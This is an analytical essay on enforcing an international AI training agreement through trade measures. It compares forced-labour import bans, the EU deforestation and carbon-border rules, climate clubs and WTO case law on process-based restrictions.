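*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. These use security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, such as whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually combine these methods with enough overlap to catch violations, but that engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the technology.

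In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that gives reason for caution about attestation reports. Someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000 could read the server's memory traffic and extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign these reports. The researchers then used the keys to defeat the protected mode of Nvidia's chips. Cloud customers may accept this risk if they trust the data centre's staff, but an inspector cannot, because the data centre's owner is the party under inspection and has physical access all year.

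All of these methods need the developer's consent, and usually its government's. The model trained with 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a non-member state was within MIRI's proposed size limit, but its developer could prove this only by admitting foreign inspectors or installing monitored chips. A government that refused to join the agreement might also refuse to allow either, in which case the valve-maker who used the model would have no proof.

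### Presumed guilty: the American forced-labour law

Governments already refuse goods because of how they were made. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) took effect in the United States in June 2022 in response to state-imposed forced labour among Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, a region of western China. Under the act, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applies a rebuttable presumption: anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a public list, is treated as made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The act sets no minimum share of value, and The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know* warns that a minor input can make a whole shipment inadmissible.

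An importer can show that the law does not apply because its supply chain has no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company. Or it can accept the connection and provide "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody used forced labour. According to Mondaq's *New Compliance Tools*, importers have 30 days to respond if CBP only suspects a connection, and 180 days to protest if CBP has established one and excluded the goods.

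Under CBP's June 2026 guidance, if information is missing for a single supplier, CBP treats the whole submission as insufficient and refuses the shipment, according to Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook*. Sworn statements alone are not enough, and neither are redacted or untranslated documents. The importer usually pays for storage during the dispute, and CBP can demand a bond worth three times the value of the goods.

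The single-supplier rule would be harsh on complex products. If each supplier of the 50-supplier machine had a 99 per cent chance of sending complete records, about 40 per cent of importers would fail even if no supplier had done anything wrong.

The official figures are hard to interpret, partly because CBP changed its method. *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reported in January that CBP had reviewed over 18,000 shipments since 2022, worth $3.81 billion, or roughly $210,000 each. According to its Cargo Systems Messaging Service, CBP now counts each import transaction as a shipment. On what appears to be the new basis, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that CBP detained 17,651 shipments between October 2024 and April 2026 and refused 10,959 of them, or 62 per cent. The detained shipments were worth $294.76 million, or about $16,700 each, so the two counts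 measure different things.

Release rates vary just as much. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026), CBP released about 6.5 per cent of the 7,325 shipments it stopped in the 2025 fiscal year. Mondaq's *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy* gives an average of about 50 per cent before the second Trump administration and 35 per cent since the law took effect. A released shipment may have had no connection to Xinjiang, so none of these rates measures how often importers overcome the presumption.

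Enforcement has also risen and fallen with little warning. The number and value of stopped shipments fell in April and May 2025, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved The Uyghur Forced Labor Law?* (2026) reported that the administration appeared to have eased its efforts, and that its predecessor had left a stack of companies it hoped to see listed. The government became more active from June 2026. That summer it added 43 companies to the list, the largest single expansion so far (Singsit, *US bans imports from 43 more Chinese firms over forced labour*, 2026). It added three Chinese genomics companies, including BGI Genomics, on 29 October, according to Newsroom America.

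Exporters can evade the law by sending Xinjiang materials to a factory in another country, which sells the finished goods as its own. CBP has flagged imports from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, among others, at high rates. A manufacturer can also reserve goods made without Xinjiang materials for the American market and sell the rest elsewhere. Murphy warns that countries without import bans will become dumping grounds for goods that others refuse.

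Officials enforcing the UFLPA know that Xinjiang produces cotton, tomatoes and the raw material for solar panels, and laboratories can test cotton for signs of where it grew. Nothing comparable links a valve to an AI model trained outside the agreement. If members presumed that every valve from a non-member state was made with such a model, the importer would need clear and convincing evidence that none of the factory's engineers had consulted one. Few factories could prove this even if it were true, so the presumption would be close to a ban on the country's valves.

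### Coordinates for every plot: the EU deforestation rule

The EU's deforestation regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. The company that first places such goods on the EU market must show that they did not come from land deforested after 31 December 2020 and that they were produced legally under local law. It has to collect the coordinates of every plot where they were produced, assess the risk that they break these rules and file a statement in an EU database. The database issues a reference number, which goes on the customs declaration.

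This puts the burden of proof on the importer without presuming that anyone is guilty. Officials can check the coordinates against satellite images, which the exporter does not control. An exporter can still attach the coordinates of a lawful farm to beans from somewhere else. In Brazil, ranchers have long moved cattle from illegally cleared land to lawful ranches before slaughter. The regulation does not let a trader mix traceable beans with beans of unknown origin and sell a matching quantity of the mixture as compliant.

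Lawmakers intended the regulation to apply from the end of 2024, then postponed it to the end of 2025 and again to 30 December 2026. Some small firms have until 30 June 2027. Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR* attributes the second delay to problems with the database and to calls for more time from businesses and governments. In early December 2026, Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) still gave 30 December as the expected start date, so there are no enforcement figures yet.

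The EU also weakened the rule while it was waiting. Companies further down the supply chain no longer have to file their own statements. Under an earlier plan, the reference number would have followed a product to the last seller, but now the first company passes it only to its immediate buyer, according to Jauns.lv's *Amazonē cērt mežus, Latvijā lec skaidas* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU expands deforestation regulation scope, but major exemptions remain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission removed leather and car seats from the list and added instant coffee and some palm-oil derivatives, which will be covered from the end of 2027.

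National laws must allow fines of at least 4 per cent of a company's EU turnover, and Ireland's draft includes possible imprisonment. The problem that caused the delays would be harder to solve under an AI agreement. Satellites can photograph a farm, which stays in one place, but a database of the AI models used in design would contain only what firms chose to enter.

### Verified data or a default: the EU carbon charge

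The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the greenhouse gases released in making cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The price follows the EU's carbon market, so that domestic manufacturers who pay for their emissions do not lose sales to foreign ones who don't. The charge covers goods imported since 1 January 2026. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2025, importers can buy the certificates they need from February 2027 and must submit their first annual declarations by 30 September that year. At the end of 2026, importers therefore owe charges on the year's goods but have not yet paid any.

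An importer can use the factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise it uses a default value that the Commission sets for the product and country of origin. For most goods the Commission adds 10 per cent to the default in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028.

Suppose the default for a type of steel is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, or 2.2 with the 2026 addition. A plant that emits 1.6 tonnes can reduce the charge by having its data verified. At an illustrative €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, this saves €45,000 on 1,000 tonnes of steel, before deductions for free allowances. A plant that emits 2.5 tonnes will accept the default, which saves its customer €22,500. The dirtiest producers can therefore avoid part of the charge unless the Commission sets the default high enough, but a higher default raises the charge for clean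 producers who cannot afford a verifier.

The Commission estimates that exempting firms that import under 50 tonnes of covered goods a year frees about 90 per cent of importers from the charge while leaving 99 per cent of the emissions covered. This works because steel and cement come from large plants in heavy shipments. Nobody has shown that use of models trained outside the agreement is similarly concentrated in a small share of firms.

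Producers can avoid part of the charge without lowering emissions by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. They can also turn the steel into products that the charge does not cover. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 such products from 2028.

An AI agreement could usefully impose a higher charge when evidence is missing, instead of refusing the good or service. But the evidence would be harder to check than it is for carbon emissions, which a verifier can calculate from fuel bills, meter readings and output, all of which leave independent records. Checking that a factory did not use a model would depend mostly on the factory's own account.

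### Who has to prove it

Drawing on these laws, members could require officials to prove that someone used a model trained outside the agreement, require importers to prove that nobody did, or judge whole states and admit goods according to their origin.

| Approach | Who needs evidence | If the evidence is missing | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove guilt | Officials, for each shipment or factory | The goods enter | Admitting goods made with an outside model |
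| Presume guilt | Importers, for every supplier | The goods stay out | Refusing lawful goods |
| Certify states | The certifying body, for each country | The country stays uncertified | Treating every firm in a country alike |

The EU's regulation on products made with forced labour, which is due to apply from December 2027, generally requires officials to prove the violation. This is the fairest approach for exporters, but officials could almost never prove that a valve was made with AI trained outside the agreement unless they had a confession, a leaked log or an informer.

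An older American law falls between the first two approaches. Murphy says the government did not fully enforce it until 2016. Under this law, CBP needs only a reasonable suspicion of forced labour to order its officers to detain goods from a company or sector, and the importer then has three months to show that a shipment was made without forced labour. Holland & Knight reports that CBP issued two such orders in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. CBP has to do the work of building a case for each order, whereas a presumption lets it stop thousands of shipments.

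Murphy would apply presumptions only where the authorities have established state-imposed forced labour, or have publicly listed a company after finding reasonable cause to believe it used forced labour. Members of the AI agreement could adopt the same limit by investigating particular factories, listing those with good evidence against them, and presuming that their later shipments were made with AI trained outside the agreement. This would spare most exporters from the presumption, but it would depend on tips from employees and rivals, and rivals have an interest in making accusations.

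Members could also share their lists. In trade agreements that Murphy collects, Guatemala promises to recognise American forced-labour decisions and presumptively ban goods from the companies involved, while Indonesia says only that it "may" recognise such decisions. A shared list would save small members the cost of investigating. But if one member listed a company by mistake or for political reasons, that listing would apply in every market in the agreement.

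### What certifying a state saves

Under jurisdictional certification, which Trager and colleagues propose, the certifying body would assess fewer than 200 governments instead of millions of shipments. An importer of the machine with 50 suppliers would have to name each supplier's country, which its purchasing records usually contain, but would not have to ask how each supplier had designed its part.

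The certifying body could judge results as well as laws. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It assesses countries on 11 outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. An AI body could similarly check whether a regulator had found unlicensed training runs, inspected data centres and punished offenders. Governments can also get evidence that customs officers lack by searching premises, questioning employees under oath and protecting whistleblowers.

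The licences in this scheme mainly concern training and large data centres. A valve-maker in a certified state who downloads an outside model and runs it on an office computer needs no licence. The state could therefore pass every assessment of its training rules while its factories used outside models. To close this gap, the certifying body would have to require each member to ban the use of outside models within its borders and search for violations. Domestic inspectors would then face the same shortage of evidence as customs officers, though they would have better powers to investigate.

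Suppose members receive a million items, 900,000 from certified states and 100,000 from elsewhere, and firms used an outside model to make 5 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Accepting only items from certified states would stop 60,000 items made with an outside model and admit another 45,000. It would also stop 40,000 items from firms that had used only permitted models or none.

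Members could let such firms prove the origin of the AI they used, much as CBAM lets a clean steel plant replace the default emissions figure with verified data. The valve-maker who used a certified state's model could then submit logs and admit auditors. But governments would have less reason to join the agreement, as they would if the penalty applied only to non-compliant models.

Companies can also disguise origin. A company in an uncertified state could send nearly finished valves to a certified state for a last polish and a new label. Officials have long experience with this form of tariff evasion, which leaves shipping records and invoices. The use of a model may leave neither. Certification therefore lets officials investigate where goods were made, a difficult but familiar task, instead of whether a model was used to make them, which is nearly impossible to determine.

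### Small exporters and trade secrets

Proving origin costs small firms a larger share of their sales. A $20,000 audit would cost the valve factory 5 per cent of its $400,000 in annual sales, but a competitor a hundred times larger only 0.05 per cent. The larger competitor probably also has lawyers and a system for storing design records. A fair rule could therefore reduce competition even if no firm were found to have broken it.

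Kenyan coffee growers struggle to supply the plot coordinates that the EU deforestation regulation requires, according to The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year*, and Kenya lacks a coordinated system for farmers' data. In Latvia, by contrast, officials used satellite data and forest registers to establish that cattle farmers were not grazing animals on deforested land. Farmers there can authorise a government agency to obtain the reference number for them, so they don't have to use the EU database themselves, according to Jauns.lv.

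Trager and colleagues propose inspecting companies on behalf of small states, which would help in the same way, but only for governments that wanted certification. Murphy suggests that enforcement authorities publish risk assessments for whole industries, so that small importers do not have to repeat the research. For AI, approving each model once for all its users would probably help most.

Records can also expose trade secrets, since a complete log of an engineer's exchanges with a model could contain the valve's dimensions, failed designs and the customer's requirements. Carmakers' suppliers have already refused to reveal code under the American connected-vehicle rule, and CBP rejects redacted documents in forced-labour cases. An exporter might have to choose between losing the market and giving its designs to a foreign government whose manufacturers might want them.

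An independent auditor could read the logs at the factory and report only whether they met the standard. The factory could also deposit hashes of its files in advance, which reveal nothing about the design, and disclose the originals only if a dispute arose. Trager and colleagues want domestic regulators to deal directly with model developers, partly to keep an international body from becoming a channel for industrial espionage. Under these arrangements, member states would have to accept conclusions based on evidence they had not seen. They would accept these most readily from auditors in other member states, but the exporters with the most to prove are in states that have not joined.

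## Choosing the form and size of the penalty

When officials have weak evidence, the choice of penalty determines how much damage their mistakes do. A factory may lose its customer if officials wrongly refuse a shipment of its valves, but if they wrongly charge a 5 per cent duty, the importer pays $2 extra for each $40 valve and can reclaim it on appeal.

### Five forms of penalty

Members could ban imports, charge a duty, exclude firms from public contracts or require labels. A duty could depend on how much AI contributed to a product, or it could be the same for everything a non-member exports.

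| Penalty | What officials must find out | Who loses most | What members do when the state joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on goods made with outside models | Which model each firm and supplier used | Firms that used one, and their customers | End the ban and decide what to do about the state's older models |
| Duty scaled to AI content | Which model, and how much it contributed | Firms that rely most on outside models | End the duty and decide what to do about older models |
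| Uniform duty | The country of origin | All the state's exporters, and their customers | Set the rate to zero |
| Exclusion from public purchasing | The bidder's nationality, or the models it uses | Government suppliers, and taxpayers | Admit the state's firms to the next tender |
| Mandatory labels | Which model each firm and supplier used | Firms whose customers care about the label | Change the labels on new stock |

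The scaled duty looks the fairest, but it needs the most information and may raise almost nothing. The valve factory in the earlier example paid $200 for an outside model and used it to design 10,000 valves. Even a 100 per cent duty on that $200 would add only two cents to each valve. The model saved the factory $6 a valve, but nobody can document that figure reliably.

Public buyers can investigate more easily than customs officers. They deal with a limited number of bidders, can ask for design records before choosing one, and can include a right to audit in the contract. But like Section 889, the exclusion would not affect firms with no government customers. Firms from a newly admitted state might also wait years for existing contracts to end.

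Labels need as much tracing as a ban on the same goods, since a label is useless if nobody can check it. They also depend on buyers caring how the AI was trained, and a plumber choosing a valve probably cares more about price and fit. Sellers who were unsure about their suppliers might put a warning on everything. Labels could still be a sensible first step, because firms would have to start asking suppliers about their models before a mistake became expensive.

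A penalty based on the model used causes a problem when a non-member joins, because its developers may already have trained models above the agreement's limits. If members accept those models, a government can finish a large training run before joining. If members reject them, the new member's exporters keep paying the penalty. A uniform duty avoids this problem because it depends only on membership. Members can also raise it in steps, or lower it while a government passes the laws it needs to join.

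### The climate club

The best-known argument for a uniform duty comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) examines why countries do so little to cut emissions when they would all benefit from larger cuts. A country pays the full cost of its own cuts, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, and a country with a tenth of the world's output suffers $2.50 of it. Acting alone, that country has reason to charge polluters only $2.50 a tonne. On these assumptions, the average carbon price across all countries would be about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

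Voluntary agreements improve this only slightly. In a simplified version with identical countries, Nordhaus found that only groups of two or three countries are stable. In a larger group, each member does better by leaving, because it still benefits from the others' emissions cuts.

His solution is a club whose members charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put the same percentage duty on all imports from non-members. To test it, he divided the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. He tried four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne) with eleven duties, from zero to 10 per cent. For each of the 44 combinations, a computer program started with one set of members and picked groups of regions at random. It let the regions in a group join or leave the club if they would gain by it, and stopped when it could find no group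 that would gain.

Without a duty, no region joined at any carbon price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, duties of 2 per cent or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent duty achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains, but two regions were still outside at 6 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent duty did not bring in every region. With medium duties, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the duty, which did them little harm when the club was small.

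The high target fails because the cost of joining rises much faster than the cost of staying out. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so quadrupling the carbon price makes joining about sixteen times as expensive, while the duty on non-members stays the same.

Nordhaus preferred a uniform duty to one based on the carbon in each product because he wanted to persuade countries to join, and a carbon duty misses most of what they emit. American coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions, for example, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. Carbon duties are also complicated to design, and in his model they did little to promote deep cuts in emissions. A duty on AI content would have a similar weakness, because it would barely affect a state whose training runs were dangerous but whose firms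 exported hardly anything made with the resulting models.

The results depend partly on members profiting from the duty. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business, and so pay part of the tax. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the carbon price is $25, the duty is 4 per cent and the other rich countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without the duty, but would gain it $44.1 billion with the duty. With the duty, the country avoids a $15.6 billion trade loss by joining and gains $36.7 billion by taxing countries still outside. Without that second gain, it would still come out ahead, but by only $7.4 billion. When Nordhaus varied the tariff rate at which importers gain most by a factor of six, participation hardly changed.

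He also assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. A government that had rejected the agreement might ignore that ban. He presented the club as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warned that it could endanger the open trading system.

### From carbon to AI

An agreement to license large training runs resembles the club with a low carbon price, since members can keep most of the benefits of AI and pay moderate compliance costs. Members of an agreement to halt frontier training give up much more, while the duty on outsiders may stay the same, so it resembles the club with a $100 carbon price.

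The comparison with climate clubs becomes less favorable over time. In *Dynamic climate clubs*, Nordhaus (2021) extended the single-period 2015 model to many periods and concluded that trade penalties could support deep emissions cuts only alongside rapid progress in clean technology, which makes membership cheaper. Under an AI halt, members would give up more by staying in the agreement as AI progressed outside it.

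In the climate model, the amount a country saves by leaving does not depend on how much the others cut emissions. But a government that thinks it is in an AI race gains more by leaving when its rivals have stopped, because it can build a lead. A larger coalition can therefore increase both the penalty for staying outside and the incentive to leave.

A climate club can succeed even if some regions stay out. In Nordhaus's model, with a $50 carbon price and a 6 per cent duty, the world gained $228 billion a year even though two regions did not join. An AI halt would fail if its two holdouts were the United States and China. Across the model's 40 combinations of carbon price and non-zero duty, the United States joined 70 per cent of the time and China 63 per cent. Nordhaus noted that a catastrophic threshold, beyond which damage becomes unlimited, could also make coalitions unstable, but he did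 not model one. People who fear superintelligence believe that AI has such a threshold and that a single developer could cross it.

The model also assumes that countries carry out what they ratify. A carbon tax is public, but a member could train AI in secret while its exporters kept duty-free access. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes between incentives to join, to remain and to comply, and proposes payments that reward members for reducing emissions. A duty on non-members gives countries a reason to join and remain, but members can use it against a cheater only after they detect the cheating.

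Payments may be especially important at the beginning. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* describes a model in which the best policy is to use only rewards while few participants cooperate, then switch to punishment once enough of them do. The paper notes that punishment is very difficult to arrange between states. The Montreal Protocol followed a similar sequence, gaining India and China with money before its trade restrictions put serious pressure on the remaining outsiders. A small AI coalition might therefore do better to offer access to chips, models or funds first, and introduce a duty once its market was large enough for the duty to influence outsiders.

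### Evidence from other treaties

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping, security, and trade and finance. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims.

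The finding supports an import ban less strongly than Trager and colleagues suggest, because it concerns treaties about trade, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It does not show that a treaty on another subject works better if members restrict trade with outsiders.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. They found no similar benefit from complaint procedures, oversight or transparency rules. This suggests that an AI agreement should not rely on inspections and reports alone. But their examples of enforcement are financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, which punish members for breaking promises, while an output penalty mainly targets states that have not joined the agreement.

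The evidence also cannot establish that enforcement caused the better results, because governments may accept strong enforcement only when they already intend to comply. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child from governments' motives for signing it. Hoffman's team linked the convention to more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for ignoring it.

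The scoring method is another limitation. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A small effect measured in a large study can therefore score higher than a large effect measured in a small study, so the scores are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size. Researchers have also measured the effects of very few of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

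The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already specified comparisons of treaties by subject, enforcement and study design, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing which gave striking results.

### When a firm would switch

The size of the duty matters to a firm only in combination with its chance of getting caught. Suppose an outside model cuts a manufacturer's costs by 4 per cent of the product's price, 60 per cent of its sales go to members, and the duty on goods made with the model is 10 per cent. If the manufacturer bears the whole duty and sells as much as before, certain detection would cost it 6 per cent of its total sales. Giving up the model pays when

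detection rate × share of sales to members × duty > saving

In this case the detection rate must exceed 4 / (0.6 × 10), or about 67 per cent. With a 25 per cent duty, it must exceed about 27 per cent. Small changes in the firm's circumstances greatly change the required rate.

| The firm's situation | Detection needed at a 10% duty | Detection needed at a 25% duty |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 67% | 27% |
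| The model saves 8% of the price | No rate is enough | 53% |
| Only 20% of sales go to members | No rate is enough | 80% |
| The firm gives up the model only for members' orders | 40% | 16% |

The last row shows how a penalty can appear to work better than it does. A firm with a separate design office for members' orders gives up the saving on only 60 per cent of its sales, so it complies at a lower detection rate. It still uses the outside model for all other orders, so the model's developer keeps the income from them. The figures leave out the cost of the second office.

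A higher duty can compensate for poor detection only up to a point. If officials caught one case in twenty, the duty in the original example would have to exceed 133 per cent. But a manufacturer whose profit is 12 per cent of the price would stop selling to members rather than pay that much. If it avoids the cost of producing the goods it no longer sells, any duty above 12 per cent hurts it about as much as a ban. The detection rate would then have to exceed 56 per cent, however high the duty. To deter the firm at a lower detection rate, members would need to add fines for past shipments or bar it for several years.

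A firm that can pass the duty on to its customers bears less of it itself but loses some sales. Whether that strengthens or weakens the deterrent depends on how easily customers can switch to another supplier. None of this applies to a uniform duty, which the firm pays whichever model it uses.

### Why a government may still refuse

A government weighs benefits that do not appear in any firm's accounts. Its armed forces might use an advanced model to plan operations, find weaknesses in an enemy's computers or design weapons. Its intelligence services might use one to read intercepted messages. These uses produce no exports, so no duty applies to them. Public hospitals and schools can also benefit without exporting anything.

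Suppose a non-member's exports to members equal 10 per cent of its national income. If exporters absorb a 10 per cent uniform duty and sell as much as before, the country loses 1 per cent of its national income each year. That is a serious loss, but many governments spend more than twice that on their armed forces. A government that expects AI to decide the next war could treat the duty as another military expense, while one that wants AI mainly for economic growth might not think the loss worthwhile.

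The duty could still slow military AI indirectly. Trager and colleagues point out that private companies do most frontier development, and lost sales leave them with less money for training. But a determined government could replace the money with subsidies or military contracts. Withholding chips is harder to offset, because military training runs need them as much as commercial ones.

Members could raise the duty until it outweighed the military benefit, but they do not know how much the other government values that benefit. A higher duty would also cost members more.

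### Who pays and who gains in member states

Under a trade penalty, members' consumers lose access to cheaper or better goods, and their manufacturers pay more for parts. If a member's pump-maker pays 10 per cent more for valves, it is less able to compete with a pump-maker in a country without the duty. Members would then face demands to tax imported pumps as well.

How much of a duty foreign sellers pay depends on the importer's size. A small country can rarely force down world prices, so its own buyers usually pay nearly all of the duty. Even large countries may gain less than Nordhaus assumed. Economists found that buyers in the United States paid almost the full cost of the American duties on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. If that happened under an AI agreement, members would have less reason to impose the penalty and foreign exporters would feel less pressure.

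The penalty would benefit some firms in member states, especially AI companies whose foreign competitors were shut out. These firms would have reason to ask for a higher duty, a broader definition of an outside model, and standards that matched what they already did. They might sincerely believe that foreign models were unsafe. Governments would struggle to tell whether a given request would reduce risk or only limit competition.

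Existing members could also have a financial reason to keep others out. In Nordhaus's example, the United States gains $36.7 billion a year from taxing non-participants, and would lose that gain if they all joined. His model avoids the problem because members cannot refuse a region that wants to join.

Open accession would give a real agreement the same protection. Any state that met published standards would have a right to join, and its penalty would end automatically. The certifying body would decide whether a state met the standards, rather than the governments that collect the duty. Trager and colleagues want the body's board to include technical experts and civil society as well as states with and without frontier AI. They also want its procedures to prevent states from using it for unrelated political ends.

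These rules would limit protectionism if the certifier had to decide by a deadline and give its reasons. Members could also put the revenue into a fund that helps poorer states set up regulators, so that no treasury profited from delays in certification. But fair access to certification is of little use if the standard itself favours the founders' companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might start the agreement and admit others later, and Poirier and Hoffman found some evidence that treaties negotiated in smaller forums work better. A small group is also more likely to write rules that suit its own industry, and those rules would protect that industry even if the certifier applied them impartially.

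## World trade rules on how a good was made

If members of the AI agreement ban machine parts designed with an outside model, a foreign valve-maker may lose customers, and its government can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Almost every major exporter is one of the WTO's 166 member countries (called "WTO countries" here to distinguish them from members of the AI agreement). A WTO country keeps its WTO rights whether or not it joins the AI agreement.

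In a two-page appendix to their 2023 proposal, Trager and colleagues conclude that restrictions on importing AI products and exporting chips are "prima facie" (at first sight) lawful under trade law. Most of their argument concerns the exceptions to the trade rules. But a government needs an exception only if it has broken a rule, and it must then prove that the exception applies.

### Two identical valves

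The ban could breach three articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article I requires a WTO country to treat goods from every other WTO country no less favourably than like goods from anywhere else. Article III requires it to treat imported goods no less favourably than like goods made at home. Article XI prohibits import bans and quotas. Governments may charge duties instead, but only up to the maximum rates they have promised.

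A rule that stopped only imported valves would plainly breach Article XI. Members could avoid this by banning the sale of any valve designed with an outside model, whether imported or domestic. A government may enforce such a ban on imports at the border, and Article III then applies instead of Article XI.

Under Article III, the outcome depends partly on whether a valve designed with an outside model and one designed without it are like products. WTO panels, usually three experts who judge a dispute, compare physical properties, uses, buyers' tastes and tariff codes. In 2001 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, applied these criteria to France's ban on asbestos and decided that the panel should have considered the cancer risk when comparing asbestos with safer fibres. That risk came from the product itself, whereas two valves made from the same steel to the same drawing have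 the same properties, uses and tariff code. Only buyers' tastes could distinguish them, and few buyers ask which software was used to design a valve, so a panel would almost certainly find them to be like products.

The complaining government would still have to show that the rule puts imports at a disadvantage. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that firms use an outside model for 60 per cent of goods from uncertified states and 5 per cent of goods from certified ones. A ban worded identically for everyone would then exclude twelve times as large a share of the goods from uncertified states. The Appellate Body confirmed in 2014, in a dispute over seal products, that a neutrally worded rule can breach Articles I and III through its unequal effects. It also decided that a government's good reasons for the rule can justify it only under the exceptions.

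Certifying whole states raises a problem that a GATT panel identified in 1952. Belgium charged a levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family-allowance systems resembled its own. Norway and Denmark complained, and the panel found that Belgium could not distinguish between countries in this way. An import ban or a uniform duty that applies only to uncertified states makes the same kind of distinction, based on AI oversight instead of family allowances.

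Every version of the penalty is therefore likely to break at least one of these rules. Trager and colleagues' conclusion holds only if an exception covers the ban.

### Tuna and dolphins

The argument over process and production methods became prominent when Mexico complained about an American ban on its tuna. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews can catch the tuna by encircling the dolphins with a net. American law banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the rate of the American fleet, and Mexico could not meet this condition.

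The panel ruled for Mexico in 1991. It reasoned that rules on killing dolphins did not regulate tuna as a product, so Article III did not cover them and the American measure was an import ban. It rejected the exceptions for protecting animals and conserving resources because the dolphins were outside American jurisdiction. The panel thought that applying the exceptions there would let each country dictate the others' policies. Mexican crews also could not know the permitted dolphin death rate in advance, because it depended on how many dolphins the American fleet killed in the same period.

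The European Community then challenged a related American ban on tuna from countries that bought tuna from Mexico. In 1994 a second panel accepted that a government could sometimes protect resources outside its borders, but it rejected measures that would work only if they forced other governments to change their policies. The valve ban would fail by that reasoning, because refusing a valve does nothing about dangerous training unless developers or their governments respond.

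Neither report became binding. Under GATT procedures at the time, every government had to agree to adopt a report, including the one that lost. Mexico did not press for adoption of the first report, and the United States blocked the second. John Knox, in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, says the 1991 decision still made conflicts between trade agreements and environmental laws notorious. Governments discussed reforms but agreed on none, and he credits the Appellate Body with the eventual change in approach.

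Many officials concluded from the tuna reports that trade law forbids any measure based on how foreigners make a product. Charnovitz (2002), in *The Law of Environmental 'PPMs' in the WTO*, calls this a myth and concludes from the case law that the WTO does not prohibit these measures in themselves. He distinguishes rules about how a producer made a product from rules about the policies of the exporting country's government. The American tuna law was the second kind, because a careful Mexican crew could not sell its catch in the United States if the rest of the fleet killed too many dolphins. A ban on valves designed with an outside model is mainly the first kind, and jurisdictional certification is the second.

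Kennedy (1998), in *The Illegality of Unilateral Trade Measures to Resolve Trade-Environment Disputes*, takes the opposing view. Supporters of this view point out that Article III refers to products, and fear that importing countries with large markets could otherwise impose their labour, environmental and social laws on everyone else. Poorer countries have made the same objection. At a summit in April 2000, developing countries rejected attempts to make market access depend on environmental and labour standards.

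Robert Howse and Donald Regan replied in 2000 that the text of the GATT does not support a strict division between products and processes. In their view, a process rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign producers may comply with Article III without needing an exception. The later seal-products ruling makes that argument difficult to apply to the valve. However, a panel did examine the EU's seal rules under Article III, even though those rules depended on who had hunted the seal and why. Trachtman (2017), in *WTO Trade and Environment Jurisprudence*, writes that the prevailing position generally lets a government keep an environmental measure that breaks a trade rule, subject to conditions meant to prevent abuse.

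### Shrimp and turtles

The Appellate Body set out most of those conditions in a dispute over shrimp. Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles, so the United States required its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which are grids with an escape hatch that let most turtles out of the net. According to the analysis *US Shrimp*, a 1989 law then banned imports of shrimp caught with methods that might harm turtles unless the American government had certified the exporting country. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

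The United States defended the law under Article XX, which lists the GATT's general exceptions. A government must first show that its measure fits one of the listed purposes, such as protecting health or conserving natural resources. It must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which prohibits disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in similar conditions.

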